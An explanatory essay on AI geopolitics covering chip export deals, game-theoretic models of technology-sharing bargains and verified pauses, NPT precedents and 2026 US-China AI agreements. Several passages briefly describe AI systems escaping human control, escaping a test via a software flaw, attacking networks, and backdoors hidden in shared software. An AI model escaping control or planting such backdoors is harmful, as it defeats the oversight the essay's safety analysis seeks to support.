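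The United States delivered more slowly than it had promised. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, 7 percent of the preliminary annual figure. American companies were also to operate much of the new campus, so the UAE would not control all the computing power on its territory.

Qatar accepted similar terms in November 2026. Up to 100,000 chips will go to QAI, its national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies run in Qatar. The deal requires checks on customers and on physical and remote access, and American officials will monitor compliance. The U.S. Department of Commerce links the deal to an earlier economic partnership supposedly worth at least $1.2 trillion. That is more than five times Qatar's yearly economic output, so much of the money may never arrive. Even a small part would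 still be a large return for letting companies sell chips at full price.

The UAE had to choose between the United States and China for its hardware, but it could still use models from either country. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

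### Will other countries become vassals?

In 2018, Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries might have no choice but to become a "vassal state" of the United States or China. He imagined such a country telling its supplier, "You got my data, I will do what you want", in return for help feeding its poor.

Chavez (2023), in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, replied that AI was less of a contest between two countries than Lee had thought. Britain, Singapore, Canada and others had strong AI industries, and India ranked second for AI talent, although only 59th for infrastructure. The UAE had released its own language model, Falcon. Chavez suggested that less advanced countries buy foreign AI at first, build valuable data in their own languages and use open models to specialize in niches. He had worked for Google and Microsoft, which would profit from foreign customers, but countries could follow his advice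 without buying from them.

Chavez's evidence also shows that the United States and China were far ahead. Together they produced about half of the important AI research he cites, while the next country, usually India, produced 5 to 7 percent. Falcon's developers trained it on Amazon's computers. Chavez was right that other countries can compete in parts of AI, but the most capable models of 2026 still come from American and Chinese developers.

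Buyers can also bargain, especially before they choose a supplier. In the earlier example, a tax office that would have to pay $6 million to switch could be charged an extra $6 million at renewal. If an American and a Chinese company both foresee this, each should be willing to discount the first contract by up to $6 million to win it. The office could then pay $8 million a year for the first three years and $12 million a year for the next three, the same total as paying $10 million a year throughout. If only one company had bid at first and charged the usual $10 million a year, the office would have paid $6 million more over the six years.

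This competition helps countries that both the United States and China want to supply. The Gulf states have cheap energy and enormous investment funds, so they could ask for hundreds of thousands of chips. Ghana has much less to bargain with. Lee's prediction is therefore most plausible for poor countries, but a supplier may try least to control those countries because it has less to gain from them. Chavez accepts that many poor countries could become dependent, and he wants the United States to help them with infrastructure, training and technical advice. Otherwise, he warns, China may build closer ties with them.

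Countries find it harder to use both American and Chinese AI when one of the suppliers objects. In May 2025, the US government warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. Soon afterward, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, but her office quickly withdrew the statement. Malaysia's data centers rely heavily on Nvidia, so the country had a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States. The United States would have had much more trouble stopping Malaysian companies from downloading DeepSeek's models.

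A supplier gives its customers a reason to leave if it uses their dependence as leverage too often. CSET illustrated this risk in 2020 with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT to strengthen sanctions against Iran, and China began to explore alternatives. A payment network is hard to replace because other banks have to join the new one too, but a ministry with its own chips can switch to an open-weight model without waiting for anyone else.

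## Can a leading country gain by sharing technology with a rival?

Third countries can offer money, data or diplomatic support in return for help. A rival can also offer to stop trying to overtake the country that helps it, which may be worth more. If the leading country values this enough, helping could be worthwhile even though the rival becomes stronger. The argument's fifth premise, that the helper gets nothing in return that outweighs its loss, would then be false even for rivals, the case where it seems most plausible.

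In a technology-sharing bargain, the leading country shares some technology and the lagging country gives up pursuing a different one. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses a mathematical model to find when two rivals would keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it.

### How the bargain works

In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. One future discovery will produce transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough so large that it ends the race, but neither state knows which discovery it will be. Each period has four steps:

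1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. If a discovery produces TAI, the race is over.
4. Otherwise, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

If only one state has a discovery, that state receives its full benefit in every later period. If both have it, each receives half, so a leader that shares a discovery gives up half the benefit. After the race, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser incurs a loss.

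Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap the same size. When the leader reaches TAI, it keeps its last discovery to itself. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends permanently and both states do whatever they would have done without it, which may be to race. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger.

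The leader is then certain to reach TAI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting.

Stafford and Trager define sharing broadly to include training foreign scientists, explaining how to operate a technology safely, passing on policy approaches for managing its risks, and simply not imposing export controls. Most strategy assistance, as defined in this reference, would count. But a rival that can read published strategies for free would probably show little restraint in return for policy advice alone.

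### A worked example

Stafford and Trager illustrate the bargain with these values, measured against a cost of 1 for one period of research:

| Symbol | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.95 | What a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth now |
| ν | 0.4 | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a given period |
| θ | 0.1 | Chance that a discovery beyond the leader's current knowledge produces TAI |
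| λϕ | 0.25 | Harm λ from a failure times its probability ϕ, for each state that does research |
| α | 0.9 | Total benefit per period from one discovery |
| τ | 1 | Winner's benefit per period after TAI |
| κ | 4 | Loser's cost per period after TAI |

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, receiving 1 in every future period is worth 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 today. Sharing a discovery halves the leader's benefit from it, a loss of 0.45 per period, or about 8.6 in present value. The payoff is 19 for winning the race to TAI and −76 for losing it.

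Stafford and Trager found that the two states can make a deal only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. The payoffs that follow from their assumptions show why:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal, compared with racing | Leader's gain from keeping the deal, before the cost of sharing | Leader's cost of sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 11.7 | 8.6 | The laggard refuses |
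| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 9.3 | 8.6 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | The leader refuses |

At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. At a gap of three, the laggard would accept the deal, but it is so unlikely to win that the leader would rather keep its discoveries and take the risk. The leader gains less from the deal as the gap grows, so it also refuses at every larger gap. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

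In the argument for withholding, *r* is the value of what the helper gets in return. Here it corresponds to the leader's gain from keeping the deal, which exceeds the leader's loss at gaps of one and two. So the fifth premise can be false for a rival, but it becomes true again once the leader is far enough ahead to feel safe.

### Why can higher stakes help?

In this example, a deal is possible only because losing is so damaging, although one might expect a more valuable prize to make cooperation harder. If κ is 1 instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race. At a gap of one, its gain from keeping the deal drops from 11.7 to 7.4, which is less than the 8.6 it would give up by sharing. With κ at 1, the leader refuses at every gap, although the laggard would always accept.

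Higher stakes also make the laggard more reluctant to give up. If κ were 20, the laggard would refuse a deal at gaps of one to three and the leader would refuse at gaps of six or more, so they could agree only at gaps of four or five. Raising the stakes can make a deal easier, but it also changes how far apart the two states need to be to reach one.

If α, the benefit of ordinary discoveries, is low enough, a laggard that is far behind stops doing research without any deal, so the leader has no need to share. If α is too high, a deal fails whatever the gap between the two countries, because the leader loses too much by sharing and the laggard gains too much from its own research. The Goldilocks effect occurs at values in between, provided that discoveries are frequent, each has only a small chance of producing TAI, and the stakes are high.

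### Why not simply pay the rival?

A leader that wants to keep its knowledge to itself could offer the laggard money instead. But if it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments avoid this problem but can create another.

Suppose the laggard would give up once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at a gap of ten, since it would have nothing left to fear. At a gap of nine, the laggard knows the next discovery will probably end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and stops paying at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to race at eight. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so neither side agrees to the deal.

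Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard can return to the race with the same chance as before, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager found that sharing can succeed where payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but TAI is still far off. In other cases only payments work. Payments also let the gap grow, which makes the laggard less likely to re-enter the race after an unexpected event.

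For the United States, sharing technology has one advantage over cash as a way to influence a rival. But the advantage comes from keeping the rival strong enough to be dangerous, which many governments would find hard to accept.

### What if one side cheats?

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also studied what happens when one state can hide something.

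If the laggard can do research in secret, it may be able to reach TAI first while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. It has to leave its secret discoveries unused, because using them would reveal the research, as would a failure during testing. The leader refuses to share in cases where this cheating benefits the laggard, but in other cases it doesn't, especially when TAI is many periods away or failures are likely or damaging. Stafford and Trager suggest that a little cheating could even help, since it might persuade a reluctant laggard to join without worrying the leader too much.

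If the leader can instead hide its discoveries, the laggard can't demand an older discovery each time the leader makes a new one. The leader could promise to share on a fixed schedule, but then bad luck can look like cheating. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead, has to share one every three periods, and has a 0.4 chance (ν) of making a discovery in each period. There is about a 1 percent chance that it discovers nothing for nine periods. It would then have nothing to share at the third transfer, and the deal would collapse even though nobody had cheated. Stafford and Trager still found parameter values for which such a deal works.

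Each version includes only one of these problems, so one state can still see what the other is doing. The United States and China would face both at once.

### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty this kind of bargain?

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In Article IV, all members promised to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Civilian nuclear technology corresponds to the ordinary discoveries in the model, and the bomb corresponds to transformative AI (TAI).

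The United States tried withholding nuclear technology before it tried sharing it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the entire American nuclear program secret and effectively banned the release of sensitive data, even on industrial uses. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949. By the mid-1950s, Western governments were helping other countries with nuclear energy. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sent 21 tons of heavy water for it the next year. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls this a turning point for India's nuclear weapons ambitions, because the reactor's design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974.

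India received this help more than a decade before the NPT and never joined the treaty, so its case shows the danger of sharing without a firm promise of restraint. American officials have long disagreed about what to conclude from such cases, and the National Academies describe a continuing debate over whether export policy should rely on "denial" or on "constructive engagement" to bring other countries into the non-proliferation system.

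Dane Swango, whose 2014 article Stafford and Trager discuss, rejects the idea that the NPT was a deal in which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping the states that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside. If he is right, joining the treaty did little to improve a state's access to civilian nuclear technology.

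Stafford and Trager reply by looking at what the other countries demanded. By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Many countries objected that this would permanently divide the world into those with the bomb and those without, and the superpowers revised the draft from late 1967 to include the promises about civilian technology. Swango himself writes that nonaligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join without receiving something in exchange. Both accounts can be largely right, because American officials may have regarded the promise as a minor concession while other governments regarded it as a condition for signing.

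### Did sharing prevent or spread nuclear weapons?

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty some of the credit, although many of the countries that didn't build them also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

The evidence on civilian help is less favorable. Stafford and Trager cite 2009 work by Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann suggesting that countries that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig studied sensitive assistance, and Fuhrmann studied peaceful cooperation agreements. A country that already wanted a bomb had more reason to seek such help, which could explain part of the pattern. But the India case shows how civilian equipment can contribute directly to a weapons program.

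Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons program. This finding has a similar weakness, because a country with no interest in a bomb loses little by joining. Together, his findings suggest that nuclear help was risky on its own, but less so when the recipient had made a binding promise. After India's explosion, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Gibbons (2020), also cited by Stafford and Trager, found that this requirement persuaded some countries to join the treaty.

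The treaty's punishments are also milder than the model's grim trigger, in which one broken promise by the leader ends the deal forever. The countries with nuclear weapons had promised to give them up eventually, but a 2006 article from the Council of American Ambassadors says they "never really delivered". Yet nearly all the members stayed, and there were 187 of them by 2000, according to the U.S. Department of State's *NPT Article IV* (2000). Something besides the promised exchange must have kept many members in, such as inspections, alliances or the fear that their neighbors would also leave. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, fears that more nuclear arsenals would "inevitably" lead a good number of countries to follow, according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

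The NPT's biggest weakness as a precedent is that the superpowers used it to stop weaker countries from building a weapon that both superpowers already had. Neither gave up the nuclear race in return for the other's technology. In an AI version, the United States might supply Brazil with chips in return for Brazil agreeing not to build frontier models. Getting China to accept those terms would be much harder.

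### Is it safer to know how strong a rival is?

A bargain also gives each side information about the other, which can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines this effect when states can move faster by cutting back on safety.

They built on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also describes. Each competitor has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that it avoids a disaster. A competitor with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to one with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner has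 an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, a state that is ahead by a score of *d* wins with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows extremely large, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described, in which the best score always wins.

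In that extreme case, if both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. Here η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing to its rival. If η is 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If its lead shrinks to 0.09, it chooses 0.1, because any more caution would let the laggard win.

States that learn they are far apart can therefore relax, while states that learn they are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy in less decisive races and can be more dangerous in highly decisive ones. In their plotted example, the change comes when *m* is about 6.

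The paper illustrates this with two episodes from the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented this buildup. But the launch of Sputnik accurately showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its own satellite program in response. These episodes show how each effect could work, but two chosen examples can't show which is more common.

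If the leader in a decisive AI race shares enough technology for a rival to nearly catch up, both may cut back on safety. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids part of this danger by keeping the gap constant and taking the laggard out of the race. They also argue that a small lead should not decide the race, because nobody yet knows exactly what transformative AI requires. That may change as developers learn more. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, American physicists freely published important results on nuclear fission until around 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable and they started to conceal their work.

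However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are very hostile, the risk they share can fall if the laggard catches up. One possible reason is that a state desperate to avoid domination will use a technology before it is safe. A leader would therefore need to judge how hostile its rival is as well as how far behind it is.

### Can a bargain last while computing power grows?

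A constant gap in knowledge may not stay equally safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studied a deal in which both countries pause developing stronger models but continue safety research. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI, proposes such a deal in Plan A. The plan recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The countries would pause in 2035, restart in 2040, and make their research transparent, so they would also share a great deal of knowledge with each other.

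In Gan's main example, the laggard is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the laggard makes much of its progress by learning what the leader has done, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a laggard that started cheating a year into it would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7 months.

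Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover a secret project. Gan values the pause at 2.5 for each country, an open race at 1, and a secret advance that isn't caught in time at 3.2. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 percent. Inspections that achieve this initially reduce each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. After two years they reduce it by 1.80, so both countries would rather race.

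With these values, the agreement can last until about month 19. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it, it can last until month 25, and halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 32. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. None of these versions lasts close to the five years in Plan A, so governments would need much cheaper inspections or some limit on new chips.

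Gan's model is also like Stafford and Trager's in that close rivals have trouble making a deal. If the laggard is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and in the main example the two can't sustain an agreement.

In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 essay responding to Plan A, another critic says the plan "really contains only half of a deal" because it explains how governments would monitor computing power but not how they would make decisions together.

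Secrecy inside AI companies makes restraint harder as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that share the risk of a disaster if AI gets too far ahead of safety. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, each benefits from slowing down if the other does. If a company can develop a stronger model internally before its rival learns of it, breaking an agreement to slow down becomes more tempting.

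However, in another model of two companies, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), greater transparency can at first undermine cooperation. If a company can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes worthwhile again. Fudenberg and Koh think both models might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

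### How well does the model fit AI in 2026?

Some of Stafford and Trager's assumptions fit the United States and China quite well. The United States leads in frontier models, and China is close enough to be a serious competitor. Ordinary advances in AI are valuable long before anything like TAI exists, so the leader has something to offer. A serious failure, such as an AI system that attacks computer networks around the world, could harm both countries.

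Chinese developers can learn from published research and, through distillation, from American models, so the assumption that the laggard gets knowledge only from its own research or the leader's deliberate sharing fits China poorly. Gan's example implies that such learning accounts for about 81 percent of the laggard's initial progress. He derived this figure from an assumed gap and catch-up time rather than measuring it, but even a much smaller share would weaken the bargain. China would have little reason to give up its own research for older knowledge that it would get anyway, and the American threat to stop sharing would be less effective.

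The United States could offer chips instead, since it can withhold them more effectively. But unlike the older discoveries in the model, chips could help China do its own research faster, so each shipment would make it more tempting to break the deal. It would be safer for the United States to let Chinese companies rent computing power in data centers that American officials can inspect, because it could cut off access if the companies broke the rules.

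China would also have to let the United States reach TAI first. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States would use TAI to make their nuclear weapons useless, κ would be very large, and a deal might require a much larger gap than a few months. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 suggests that it is not looking for such an agreement. The United States also could not easily prove that it would keep sharing the benefits after it had won, because China would by then have lost its main leverage.

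The United States and China have made simpler exchanges. In January 2026, the United States allowed sales of H200 chips to China without requiring China to give up any AI research, which was closer to ordinary trade. Their earlier truce over metals and the American trade blacklist was more like the model because each side could restore its restrictions if the other did, but it left both countries free to race to develop AI.

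A smaller technology-sharing bargain might be easier to reach. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States share narrow AI models that mainly help with defense. In return, competitors would make credible commitments to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal frontier models. The United States would give up less than if it shared general-purpose AI, and China would not have to abandon AI research altogether. Finding models that mainly help with defense would be difficult, since even a model meant for fixing security flaws, such as Mythos, could help an attacker.

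## Can rivals share safety knowledge without sharing capability?

Countries may find it easier to give a rival knowledge of how to prevent accidents than an AI model that fixes security flaws, because they also benefit when the rival has fewer accidents. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI system that spread across the internet, the system could soon disrupt American hospitals and power companies. The United States would have been better off helping the company prevent the accident.

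In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect that AI far more capable than people would escape human control and probably cause human extinction. This would hurt every country, whichever one built the system. But they think developers have "no robust means to steer and control" such systems. If so, the most important safety knowledge does not exist yet, so nobody can share it. They would rather have countries jointly build the means to halt AI development.

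A nation can benefit from sharing a safety method with a rival even if the method also makes the rival more capable. Suppose a failure of the rival's AI would do the nation 100 points of harm and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. A safety method that halves this chance prevents an average of 1 point of harm a year. If the method also adds 4 units to the rival's capability, and each unit does the nation 0.1 points of harm a year, sharing causes 0.4 points of harm a year. The nation should therefore share, and it should refuse only if the method would add more than 10 units.

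If the rival would have discovered half of the method by itself, sharing prevents half as many accidents and adds half as much capability. Sharing is still worthwhile, but the net benefit is smaller.

The rival might also respond to better safety by taking more risks. If its companies halve the chance that each AI system fails but then deploy twice as many systems, they will have about as many accidents as before. The helper would then have strengthened its rival without making itself safer.

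### When does a safety method add capability?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a safety method that also makes models more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A government that had shared RLHF with a rival before it was public would have given away one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT.

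Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use RLHF as an example of this problem. They list four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could backfire:

1. The research makes AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. The rival's capability grows more than the helper's.
3. The work reveals secrets about other technology. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weaknesses.
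4. The rival uses the joint project to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

A safety method can also help a rival without making its models smarter. A bank cannot use a system that reveals a customer's data in one conversation out of a hundred, but it might use one that does so once in ten million. If the race is mainly about adoption, a method that makes AI this reliable could help a rival more than a slightly better model would. A method that only prevents rare disasters would do less for adoption, so the leading nation has less reason to keep it secret.

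### Which kinds of safety knowledge are easiest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of safety work and judged that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on evaluations and infrastructure. They considered only the risks of cooperation and left the benefits to later research.

| Area | Example | A danger of sharing | How to reduce the danger |
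|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data center's hardware and security | Check only specific claims agreed in advance |
| Protocols | A common standard for reporting AI incidents | A state pushes for rules that favor its own companies | Keep to methods that both sides already know |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | Testers reveal how to get better results from a model | Start with less sensitive subjects, such as bias |
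| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses the machines to build dangerous AI | Share testing software instead of chips |

Verification means confirming a developer's claim. If a company says it trained a model on a certain data set, a verifier checks whether that is true. An evaluator might instead try to find out what data the company used, which could reveal much more.

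Rivals have previously set similar limits on what inspectors can learn. The Open Skies Treaty let countries observe one another's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors that showed a fixed level of detail. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking a limit on the size of tests, which they could do without exchanging bomb designs.

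Joint work on verification could help rivals reach larger agreements. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, halving the cost of inspections let the agreement last seven months longer. But each country would worry that the other had built a way to cheat into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would make a backdoor harder to hide, though it might not reveal a flaw in a chip.

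Protocols are written procedures and best practices. They mostly record what experts already know, so rivals can agree on them without inventing anything. Several American developers have published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies have signed a set of safety commitments. Officials could compare these documents without seeing any models. But the country that is behind may not learn much from a protocol that contains only common knowledge. The protocol would mainly help by getting both countries to use the knowledge they have.

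Incident reports are one subject for such protocols. Two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, who receives the report and how much detail to include. If an American model escaped from a test through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a report naming the flaw would help Chinese companies protect themselves, but Chinese spies could exploit the flaw before American companies had fixed it. Leaving the flaw out would make the report safer to send but much less useful.

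Evaluations can carry more risk because a tester tries to find the most a model can do. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that telling a model to think step by step raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent. A tester who explains such a technique to a rival shows the rival how to improve its own models. A good test of hacking skill could also show a rival whether its attempts to build a hacking model are succeeding.

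### How did the United States help the Soviet Union lock its nuclear weapons?

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. The United States began requiring them on its weapons in Europe in 1962. Around the same time, it shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan.

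The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding studied this and later cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Sharing the idea benefited the United States directly because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have started a nuclear war. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how to build a better bomb, so the United States could keep its weapons designs secret.

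Later versions of the locks were harder to share. Engineers built them more deeply into the weapons, and explaining them would have required long contact between specialists who might reveal sensitive designs. The United States did not share them with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001. Pakistani officials were also wary because an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

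These cases suggest that rivals can share a simple safety idea more easily than a complicated device. A rule such as "test an AI system before connecting it to the internet" resembles the early locks, because anyone can understand it and apply it. A method for detecting deception inside a model may be more like the later locks if the developer has to demonstrate it on a secret model. The locks also had a possible downside for the United States, since a government that trusts its weapons not to go off by accident may keep more of them ready for use.

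China and the United States also worked together on civilian nuclear safety for decades. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) dates the start of their scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s. China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn", and the United States was far ahead but also wanted to cooperate.

The United States and China opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing about ten years ago. Their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that helped organize a meeting of experts at the center in July 2026 (NTI (2026)). So worsening relations can stop countries from sharing safety knowledge even where sharing is safe and both once wanted it.

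### What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The American and Chinese governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Under President Trump, they did not hold more until September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start talks at their Beijing summit in May.

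| Date | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | How each side could check |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | What each side will share |
| September 2026 | A channel for messages about AI incidents | Which incidents count and what to report |
| September 2026 | A memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, to be signed "as soon as possible" | The signing itself |
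| November 2026 | People will always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary | How the promise would work |

The September agreements came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. Economic officials had met in New York a few days earlier and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The published agreement was less specific, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the incident reporting channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the Chinese state news agency, mentions the plan for a military memorandum.

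The two governments published nearly the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House also said both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. This difference is trivial in itself, but it would matter more if they also disagreed about the meaning of "incident", which neither text defines.

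Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement on military AI in a television interview after he returned (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned it (Voice of America, November 2026). China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is similar but does not mention military decisions (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

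Without a written text, outsiders can't tell what "involved" means. The word covers both a soldier who approves each strike and a general who switches on an automatic system in the morning and lets it choose targets all day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

A clearer text would still be hard to enforce. If machines decide faster than people, each military may gain by secretly leaving people out of the decision, and its rival would see the missile or drone but not whether a person or a machine chose the target. The promise also gives neither country safety knowledge. It commits both to restraint, so its value depends on the kind of verification that Bucknall and colleagues recommend rivals study together.

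### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Six countries and ten companies made more detailed safety promises in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The agreement provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

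| | Countries | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Among the signers | France, Canada | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Did not sign | United States, China | Google, Meta |

The companies' signatures may matter more than the countries'. France and Canada have no model as capable as the best American ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic know how their own models fail and can warn other signers even though the US government has not joined. Because Google and Meta have not signed, the signers may not learn about problems in some widely used models. An alert shared only among the signers would also not reach the Chinese government, although an accident in China could affect every signer.

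Any alerts American companies share would also have to comply with American law. An alert that describes a jailbreak in detail could raise the same worry as the report behind the June order against Anthropic, because a reader could use it to attack a model as well as to protect one.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN framework could include the United States and China, which the Paris Call does not, but it would need their consent to have much effect.

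One year is a short time to put an AI treaty in place. The UN General Assembly approved the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty about a year and a half after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on its main aim, and the United States and China have not agreed on the aim of an AI treaty. Independent inspectors would also need reliable ways to check what happens in data centers, and many of these methods are still in early research.

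### Has any safety knowledge changed hands?

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Almost everything the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is coordination. The American and British safety institutes, however, have collaborated by testing a model together.

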